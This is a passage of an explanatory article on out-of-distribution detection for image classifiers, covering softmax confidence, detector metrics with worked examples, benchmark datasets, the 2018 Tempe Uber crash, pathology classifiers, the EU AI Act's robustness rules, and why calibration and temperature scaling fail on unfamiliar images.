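# Why deployed image classifiers need out-of-distribution detection

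## How an image classifier answers and how detectors are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, which may hold ten kinds of object or a thousand. The developer sets the list before training, the stage at which the program's internal numbers are adjusted to fit a large collection of labelled pictures. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, once the classifier is in use, pictures for which no label on the list is right, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the picture to a person. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. One of its examples is a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie.

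### From pixels to a label

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of layers that each do arithmetic on the previous layer's output. ResNet-50, a network used in much of the research on this subject, usually receives an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. Most of the network, called the backbone, reduces these to 2,048 numbers, the image's features. The features are written as a vector a, and each entry is called an activation.

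The last layer turns features into one raw score per class, the logit. It does so with a table of weights W, which has one row for each class, and a list of constants b:

z = Wa + b

Each logit in z is thus a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A function named softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. For class i it computes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. People commonly read these numbers as probabilities. The classifier returns the class with the largest one, and the size of that largest number is the classifier's confidence.

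Suppose a food classifier has three classes (pizza, sushi and salad) and two features, and a photograph of a pizza produces a = (2, 1). The rows of W are (1.5, 1) for pizza, (0.5, 1) for sushi and (0, 1) for salad, and b is zero. The logits are then 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are roughly 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, and dividing each by the sum gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier therefore outputs the label "pizza" with a confidence of 84.4%.

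The classifier processes the selfie in the same way. It computes two features, three logits and three positive numbers that sum to 1, and one of the three dishes must get the highest number because the list has no entry for "none of these".

### Unknown classes and unfamiliar photographs

Researchers call images in-distribution (ID) if they come from the classes and kind of data the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs some 40 detection methods through the same tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) separate the two by label. For a classifier trained on classes such as airplane, bird and truck, images of apples and mountains are OOD. They also propose a definition in terms of probability, having found none in earlier work. A new source of images is OOD relative to the training source if, for any share below 100%,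 some region of the space of labelled images contains more than that share of the new source and essentially none of the training source. Photographs of cars meet this condition when the training source is a collection of animal images.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) states the rule that tests of image classifiers rely on. A picture is OOD if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. A picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it is therefore not OOD if "pole" is a known class.

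An image can also be unfamiliar when it shows a known class. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) describe a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. For this system, a bicycle is an example of semantic shift because its class is unknown, while a car at night is an example of covariate shift because its class is known but it looks different. Wang and colleagues separate the two by dividing an image's attributes into semantic ones, which determine its class, and covariate ones, which can vary without changing the class.

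The formal definitions in the literature are less clear-cut than the example. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift in the usual way, as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. For semantic shift, Wang and colleagues at one point write a formula that holds the distribution of inputs fixed, but Yang and colleagues note that a change in the labels also changes the inputs. Yang and colleagues seem to be right about photographs, since bicycles do not look like cars.

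Researchers also disagree about what a system should do with the car at night. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. Wang and colleagues want a warning for such images too, because the classifier's performance probably drops after dark. Yang and colleagues take the label-based view for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical images, where a model may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data. The disagreement matters more because detectors also react to changes in how known classes look. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily reject known classes photographed in a new way.

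Near-OOD images are hard to detect because they closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD images are easier because they plainly do not. For a classifier of ten common animals and vehicles, an image of a bottle or an apple is near-OOD because it is still a photograph of a specific object, while an image of a handwritten digit is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, based the distinction on the kind of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different.

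That rule is difficult to apply to a classifier with 1,000 varied classes, because so many things resemble at least one of them, so Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the test sets for such classifiers by how well detectors had done on them. In this setting, scores on near-OOD images are therefore lower partly by definition, and the informative figure is how much lower they are. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adds two groups to the usual pair. The "extreme" group contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which are given to a classifier of ordinary photographs, and the synthetic group imitates faults such as a broken sensor.

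### Score and threshold

A detector consists of an OOD score S(x), which gives one number for each image x, and a threshold γ. If S(x) is at least γ, the detector accepts the image as ID and the classifier's label is kept. If S(x) is lower, the detector flags the image as OOD. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is 84.4% for the pizza above.

Despite its name, the OOD score is by convention higher for images that look in-distribution (ID). When a quantity runs the other way, researchers negate it, as *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) does with its score. *MOS* sets the threshold γ so that a high fraction of ID images, such as 95%, scores above it. Choosing γ this way requires only ID images, which helps because nobody can collect in advance all the unsuitable images that a classifier will receive.

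Many detectors are post-hoc, which means they work on a trained classifier without retraining it. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic et al., 2022) describes the usual experiment. Researchers train a classifier on ID data, freeze it, feed it OOD images, compute a score from what the network produces, and measure how well the score separates ID from OOD.

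### Ten images worked by hand

Suppose the toy food classifier receives ten photographs, five of known dishes and five of other things, and the detector uses the classifier's confidence as its score.

| Photograph | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pizza | ID | 0.98 |
| Sushi platter | ID | 0.95 |
| Wall clock | OOD | 0.92 |
| Bowl of salad | ID | 0.90 |
| Slice of pizza | ID | 0.80 |
| Potted plant | OOD | 0.70 |
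| Half-eaten salad | ID | 0.60 |
| Selfie | OOD | 0.55 |
| Car park | OOD | 0.40 |
| Page of text | OOD | 0.36 |

The measures below count ID as the positive class. This often confuses newcomers, because a medical test or a smoke alarm is "positive" when it finds the unusual thing. Here a true positive is a dish that the detector accepts, and a false positive is a foreign image that it accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this convention. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that it accepts.

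Both rates depend on the threshold. At γ = 0.95 the detector accepts two of the five dishes and nothing else, so the TPR is 40% and the FPR is 0%. At γ = 0.80 it accepts four dishes and the clock, for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. At γ = 0.60 it accepts all five dishes, the clock and the potted plant, for a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the share of OOD images accepted, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. With only five ID images, the TPR moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so reaching 95% means accepting all five. The threshold is then 0.60 and the FPR95 is 40%. Real tests come much closer to an exact 95%. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 ID test images for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the threshold accepts 42,750 of them and rejects 2,250.

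AUROC, the other common measure, needs no threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. The toy set contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The whole pizza and the sushi each score higher than all five OOD images, the bowl of salad and the slice of pizza each score higher than all but the clock, and the half-eaten salad scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Perfect separation gives 100%. A score unrelated to the image would rank the ID image higher in half of the pairs on average, so chance level is 50%.

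The same change can affect the two measures very differently because FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID images, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs. If the half-eaten salad had scored 0.38 instead of 0.60, the detector would have to lower its threshold to 0.38 to keep all five dishes. Every OOD image except the page of text would then pass, doubling the FPR95 to 80%, while the AUROC would fall only from 84% to 76%.

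The ranking of detectors can therefore depend on the measure. In one comparison by Djurisic and colleagues, with plant photographs as the OOD images, confidence had an FPR95 of 54.99% and an AUROC of 87.74%. The energy score, which is also computed from the logits, had an FPR95 of 55.72% and an AUROC of 89.95%. Confidence was slightly better by FPR95, but the energy score was better by AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues reverse the convention, counting OOD images as positive and using a score that rises with "OOD-ness". AUROC stays the same if both the labels and the score are reversed, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. In the toy set, catching all five foreign images means flagging every image that scores no higher than the clock's 0.92, which includes three of the five dishes. FPR95 is therefore 60% instead of 40% for the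 same ten scores.

### The image collections

Most of the experiments take their ID data from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1k. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles in pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on it need little compute. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, and is closer to what a deployed system handles. Good results with ten classes are weak evidence that a detector will work with a thousand, because detection can get much harder as classes are added. When Huang and Li trained one kind of network on subsets of ImageNet-1k and used plain confidence as the score, the average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

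| Collection | Role | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ID | 10 classes | 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing |
| ImageNet-1k | ID | 1,000 classes | 1.2 million for training, 50,000 for validation |
| iNaturalist | Older OOD set | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 |
| SUN | Older OOD set | 50 kinds of natural scene, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | Older OOD set | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 |
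| Textures | Older OOD set | 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 |
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD set | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K | 49,000 |
| NINCO | Near-OOD set | 64 classes | 5,879 |

The sizes given for iNaturalist, SUN and Places are for the subsets that Huang and Li selected to test ImageNet-1k classifiers, and the full collections are far larger. Huang and Li chose by hand categories that they judged absent from ImageNet-1k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found objects from ImageNet-1k categories in several popular test sets.

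SSB-hard is the harder part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The benchmark takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k, and grades them by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. To build NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every picture themselves, with a strong classifier's top five guesses on the screen to help them remember the 1,000 classes. Some decisions were close. A northern elephant seal counts as OOD because, among other differences, it lacks the ears of ImageNet's sea lion. A Sumatran orangutan does not count as OOD because the ImageNet label includes the plain word "orangutan", even though the scientific name in the label refers only to the Bornean species.

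Recent papers still use these collections. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the four older sets plus SSB-hard and NINCO, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes both near-OOD sets along with iNaturalist and Textures.

### The families of detectors

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Output-based detectors compute it from the logits or the softmax values alone. Distance-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from the features of the training images. Activation-shaping detectors clip, prune or rescale the activations before the last layer computes the logits, and then usually apply an output-based score. Gradient-based detectors measure how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in its internal numbers.

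Other families of detectors need more than a trained classifier. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the classes to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. Detectors based on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, compare an image with the names of the classes. Density-based detectors estimate how probable an image is under the training data, and reconstruction-based detectors try to rebuild the image and treat a poor copy as a sign that it is out of distribution. Zhang and colleagues did not benchmark detectors based on generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training data, because they knew of none that had yet worked at the scale of ImageNet.

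## What happens when a deployed classifier meets an unfamiliar image

Before a classifier is released, its developers choose every picture it receives. The developer of the food classifier collects photographs of pizza, sushi and salad, trains on most of them and keeps the rest for testing. Each test photograph shows one of the three dishes, so one of the classifier's three labels is always correct. After release, users choose the pictures. Some will upload a selfie or a photograph of a car park, and the classifier can still answer only "pizza", "sushi" or "salad".

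### Why test accuracy hides the problem

Krumpl and colleagues describe the images that reach a deployed classifier as a mixture in which a share π, not known in advance, comes from outside the known classes and the rest comes from inside them. Suppose the food classifier labels 95% of dish photographs correctly. If it answers every image, its accuracy on the whole stream is 0.95 × (1 − π), because any dish name is wrong for a picture without a dish. That is 93.1% if 2% of the uploads show something else and 76% if 20% do, although accuracy on the developer's test is 95% in both cases.

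The failure also produces no error message. Many programs stop with one when they receive the wrong kind of input, but a selfie is as valid an input to the classifier as a photograph of a pizza. The output is a dish name in the usual format, often with high confidence because of how the last layer and softmax work. An app that looks up the calories for each dish will then look up the calories for whichever dish the classifier assigned to the selfie. Somebody has to compare the picture with the label to notice the mistake, and people install classifiers largely to avoid looking at every picture.

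Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray, ecologists at the University of Exeter, describe the same pattern in software that identifies wild animals. In the university's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Murray warns that such a system can work badly while seeming very confident. O'Shea-Wheller adds that people often discover a failure only after it has done extensive damage. Neither names an incident there, so the remark about damage is a warning rather than a report of documented harm.

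### Why more training images do not remove it

Adding classes can't cover everything users might photograph. If the developer collects selfies, adds a fourth class for them and retrains, the classifier will handle selfies but still have no class for other unfamiliar images. A class called "other" has a similar limit, because the developer has to fill it with examples and can't collect examples of everything.

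Collecting more images of the known classes has a different limit, which *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) illustrates with camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. An animal can appear at any distance and angle, against any background, and among species the ecologist is not looking for. No collection of images covers every combination of these conditions. Test images don't either, so a low error rate in testing may not carry over to a new site.

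In a 2020 experiment, Tabak and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on the kind of data it had trained on, but as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

That figure is the worst result, and it comes from a six-year-old network. The network still got about a third of the labels right, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a model cannot identify cases outside the visual range of its training images. More data can help, but the experiment shows that training on 3 million images from many sites did not guarantee accuracy at the next site, and that the next user could not have predicted the problem from the 97%.

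The errors came mainly from the changed setting. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray present the result as a failure to carry over to new contexts, but they do not break the errors down, so species missing from the classifier's list may account for some of them. Whether a detector would have helped depends on what it is supposed to detect. Under the label-based definition, a deer at a new site is still in-distribution if "deer" is a known class, so a perfect detector of unknown classes would accept the picture and leave the wrong label in place. A detector that also reacts to changed surroundings might flag many pictures from the new site, which would at least warn the ecologist that the classifier was unreliable there.

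O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a comparison on six large medical imaging datasets in which better OOD detection did not bring better detection of mistakes on familiar data. They advise testing a classifier on labelled images from the place where it will be used, for instance with online tools that run a published model on a user's own pictures. An ecologist who did this would discover the drop in accuracy to 36% before relying on the labels. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray report no survey or conservation decision that went wrong because of this drop.

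### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software computed. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives unusually detailed evidence of how a fixed set of labels can contribute to a death.

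The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
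| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn (lidar) | Standing still and along the left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
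| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The changing labels mattered because the software used them to predict where an object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept losing the record of her movement and did not predict that she would be fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

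Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake fully only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked back at the road only about a second before the crash.

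The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture. The wrong labels were part of the chain of events, but describing the crash simply as a classifier's mistake would be misleading.

Uber's software had a "pedestrian" class, but according to the NTSB, it never applied that label to the woman because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The failure therefore involved a known class in a setting the designers had not provided for, rather than an unknown class.

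An OOD detector for camera images would not have been an obvious remedy either. The labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before the impact. More importantly, the system could already mark an object as unknown, and it did so 5.2 seconds before the impact. The problem was that the software did not treat an unknown object as a possible obstacle unless it stood directly in the car's path.

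The car had enough time to brake for the unknown object. According to the NTSB, it was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, more than a second after the software first labelled the object "other". The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, which gives a calculated stopping distance of about 42 metres. However, braking for every unknown object would have produced more of the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid.

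A separate safeguard would probably have helped more than another warning from the same software. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit might have been smaller. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

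### Rare diseases on pathology slides

Medical diagnosis offers a clearer example of an unknown class. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue, which hospitals increasingly scan into digital images. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that separates two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If the slide shows a rarer disease, the classifier must still choose one of the two.

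A detector suits this situation much better than it suits the Tempe crash. The correct diagnosis is not on the software's list, so the best it can do is withhold its answer and leave the slide to a pathologist. But the unknown disease may look familiar, since similar tumours can arise in different organs. A single slide also contains several tissues, such as tumour, fat and healthy lining, and only some of them may resemble the training data.

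Kahya and colleagues tested their own detector, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. ZIO compares each slide with written descriptions of the known diseases and with one example slide of each. They report that it consistently outperformed 40 existing detectors. The comparison may favour ZIO somewhat, because they attached the existing detectors to a ResNet-18, a small image network they had adapted to read summary vectors instead of pictures. They chose it because most of the detectors were designed for networks of that type, but they acknowledge that simpler classifiers are more common in pathology.

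The other kind of fault occurs in pathology too. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, which can change a slide's colours a great deal without changing the diagnosis. A detector that flags such a slide may prevent an error, or it may unnecessarily send a pathologist a case that the classifier labelled correctly. Detectors can also fail in a new setting. Kahya and colleagues cite work by Pocevičiūtė, who found that existing pathology detectors did not carry over well to slides from outside institutions.

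All of this evidence comes from archived slides. No patient received a diagnosis from the classifiers in the experiment, and Kahya and colleagues do not describe a case in which a hospital's software mistook a rare disease for a common one and a doctor acted on the error. Such classifiers do have to choose from a list of diagnoses, but the resulting harm to patients is hypothetical.

The same caution applies to the examples that open many papers on OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that comes upon an unexpected emergency scene, and a food-sorting line that receives foreign material to which some customers are allergic. Both are plausible, but they are presented as possibilities, with no date or place. Documented injuries from an image of an unknown class are hard to find in this literature, and Tempe, the one death among the cases here, had a different cause.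 The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such injuries are rare, because a wrong label that raises no alarm may leave nothing for an investigator to find.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose uses could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also take technical and organisational measures to make the systems "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within them or in their environment (European Commission, *Article 15*).

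Article 15 does not mention OOD detection. It lists technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A detector that withholds a label and sends the image to a person could reasonably count as part of such a plan, but a provider could choose another method. The article does mention adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model fail, but that passage concerns cybersecurity rather than ordinary unfamiliar images, such as a selfie that a user uploads to a food classifier.

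Providers must also declare the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. This is of limited help with unfamiliar images, since a provider could truthfully declare the food classifier's 95% without estimating π. The article leaves room for better measures by requiring the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions and note that earlier scholarship had paid them little attention.

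None of these duties applies yet. Leaseurope, a federation of European leasing associations, gives 2 August 2026 as the original starting date for the high-risk requirements. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. One reason they give is that the technical standards are late. Those standards are meant to give providers concrete ways to comply, so they could still name detection as a technique even though the article does not.

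The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that only checks qualities unrelated to safety does not qualify. A classifier that grades fruit by colour would presumably be excluded, but one intended to keep allergens out of food could qualify because its purpose is to prevent a health risk.

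## Why softmax confidence stays high on unfamiliar images

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence, for instance by sending every image with confidence below 80% to a person. This rule can miss images that show none of the known classes, because confidence often falls only a little on them. The softmax formula is part of the reason.

### Softmax depends only on differences between logits

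Suppose one image has the logits (8, 2, 1) and another has (4, −2, −3). Every logit of the second image is four lower, so the network found far weaker evidence for all three classes. Softmax nevertheless gives both images a confidence of 0.997. The reason becomes visible if one divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the largest logit:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_max)),

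where the sum runs over every class except the leading one. Only differences between logits remain. For both images they are −6 and −7, whose exponentials are about 0.0025 and 0.0009, so the confidence is 1/1.0034.

The same thing can happen in the toy food classifier. Its second activation has a weight of 1 for pizza, sushi and salad, so it raises or lowers all three logits by the same amount. The pizza photograph had the features (2, 1) and a confidence of 84.4%. An image with the features (2, 0) gets the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the same confidence. If the second activation measured how much a picture looks like food, the confidence would not reflect it.

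Softmax removes the overall level of the logits, which cannot be recovered from the probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that softmax is not invertible, because many different sets of logits produce the same output. This loss does no harm as long as every image shows one of the known classes, since the classifier only has to determine which one. For an image outside those classes, such as a selfie, it needs to determine whether there is enough evidence for any class, and that depends on the overall level of the logits.

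Softmax confidence is high only when there is a large gap between the leading logit and the rest. A selfie with logits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would get a confidence of only 37%, but the usual way of training a network produces large gaps.

### Training widens the gaps

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For one image, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. The pizza photograph, with 84.4% on "pizza", has a penalty of 0.17. Doubling every weight in the last layer would double the logits to 8, 4 and 2, raise the confidence to 98.0% and cut the penalty to 0.02. The predicted label would stay the same, and the classifier would be no better at recognizing pizza.

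The penalty never quite reaches zero, so a wider gap between the logits always reduces it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that when a classifier labels every image in a set correctly, multiplying all the logits by a larger number always lowers the cross-entropy. If the classifier mislabels even one image, there is one best multiplier, because the penalty for a confident mistake grows as the gaps widen. But large networks can label almost all their training images correctly, which leaves few mistakes to limit how large the logits grow.

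Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the effect in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained it with stochastic depth, a method that skips some layers at random. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would keep training.

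Researchers call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of images. If one bin has 600 images with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the only other bin has 400 images with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%.

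The ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 was 12.67%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a much smaller and older network with lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a training term that keeps weights small. They do not claim to have shown causation.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which were pretrained on a larger image collection before their final training on ImageNet. All three tended to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of them correctly, but its confidence was low enough to give an ECE of 9.4%. The common claim that neural networks are overconfident is therefore no longer true in general for ID images. These networks may still have high confidence on unknown classes, which the paper did not test.

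### Why a temperature does not solve the problem

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. After training, the developer divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted labels don't change. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images the network did not train on. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 12.67% to 0.96%.

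Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the temperature T come from the same distribution as the images the classifier later receives. A selfie sent to the food classifier violates this assumption. The developer would fit T only on images of dishes, so the classifier's confidence on selfies would not affect the value of T.

It is unclear what a calibrated answer to the selfie would be. All three labels are wrong, so a confidence that matched the accuracy would be zero, but the largest of three positive numbers that sum to 1 is at least one third. An extremely high temperature would push the confidence for the selfie towards 33%, but it would do the same for every image of a pizza.

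When the logits are divided by T, adding the same constant to all of them still doesn't change the softmax confidence. With T = 2, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) both give a confidence of 0.926. In a classifier with two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the temperature cannot change which of two images has the higher confidence, and AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. With more classes the order can change, and one of the output-based detectors uses this.

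Several experiments have tested fitted temperatures on known classes whose appearance had changed. Hekler and colleagues fitted T on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then applied it to pictures with blur, snow and other corruptions. At the two most severe of five corruption levels, scaling made EVA's calibration worse than no scaling, raising its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. For one classifier of satellite images under heavy simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. These tests concern covariate shift, so they are only indirect evidence about unknown classes, but a temperature that fails on a known class under cloud is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one.

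Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks that ranged from animal photographs to mammograms. Among single models, calibration held up best under changed conditions when the fitting step included a small number of unrelated texture images, but this often worsened calibration on ID images.

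### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many image classifiers, including ResNets, apply a function called ReLU between layers. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

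The theorem covers networks whose layers compute weighted sums, averages and maxima and apply ReLU or its close variant, leaky ReLU. These operations make the whole network piecewise affine. That means that the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits follow one simple formula,

f(x) = Vx + c,

where V has one row for each class and c is a list of constants. The theorem has one condition: no region's V may contain two identical rows. Two identical rows would mean that the logits of two classes always rise and fall together in that region. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

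The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α, which moves the point αx in a straight line away from the origin. For an image, the origin is a completely black picture. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In this last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

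α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (cₖ − cₗ),

where vₖ and vₗ are their rows of V. The rows differ, so one class has the largest product vₖ·x, unless two classes tie exactly. (Ties are the reason the theorem says "almost any" input.) The lead of that class over every other grows in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed. Each exponential in the confidence formula therefore shrinks towards zero, and the confidence approaches 1.

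In a two-class network with no bias terms, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies the gap between its logits by ten. If the gap was 1, confidence rises from 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, to 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995. A temperature of 10 would bring it back to 0.73, but multiplying the input by another ten would return it to 0.99995, so no fixed temperature can prevent the effect.

Hein and colleagues also prove that softmax alone does not cause high confidence on unfamiliar images. They consider radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax assigns nearly equal probability to each class.

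The theorem has limited relevance to photographs because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. It guarantees high confidence only for some sufficiently large α, and multiplying an image by that α may push its pixels far outside the valid range. Multiplying a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 by ten, for example, gives 5, which no camera file can contain. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover vision transformers, a widely used type of classifier, because they multiply computed numbers by one another and so are not piecewise affine.

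Hein and colleagues measured how large α has to be in practice. They scaled up images of random noise until the classifier's confidence on each reached 99.9%. The median α was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and each classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

This second result is more relevant to a deployed system, but the theorem does not explain it, because clipping the pixel values moves an image off the straight line that the proof follows. Scaling by a factor of 8.1 and then clipping would turn about two thirds of the pixels in a noise image pure white, so the test images are valid but very odd. The experiment is evidence that a classifier can confidently label meaningless images even when their pixel values are valid, while the theorem gives a reason to expect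 this when the values go beyond the valid range.

### Confidence on other image collections

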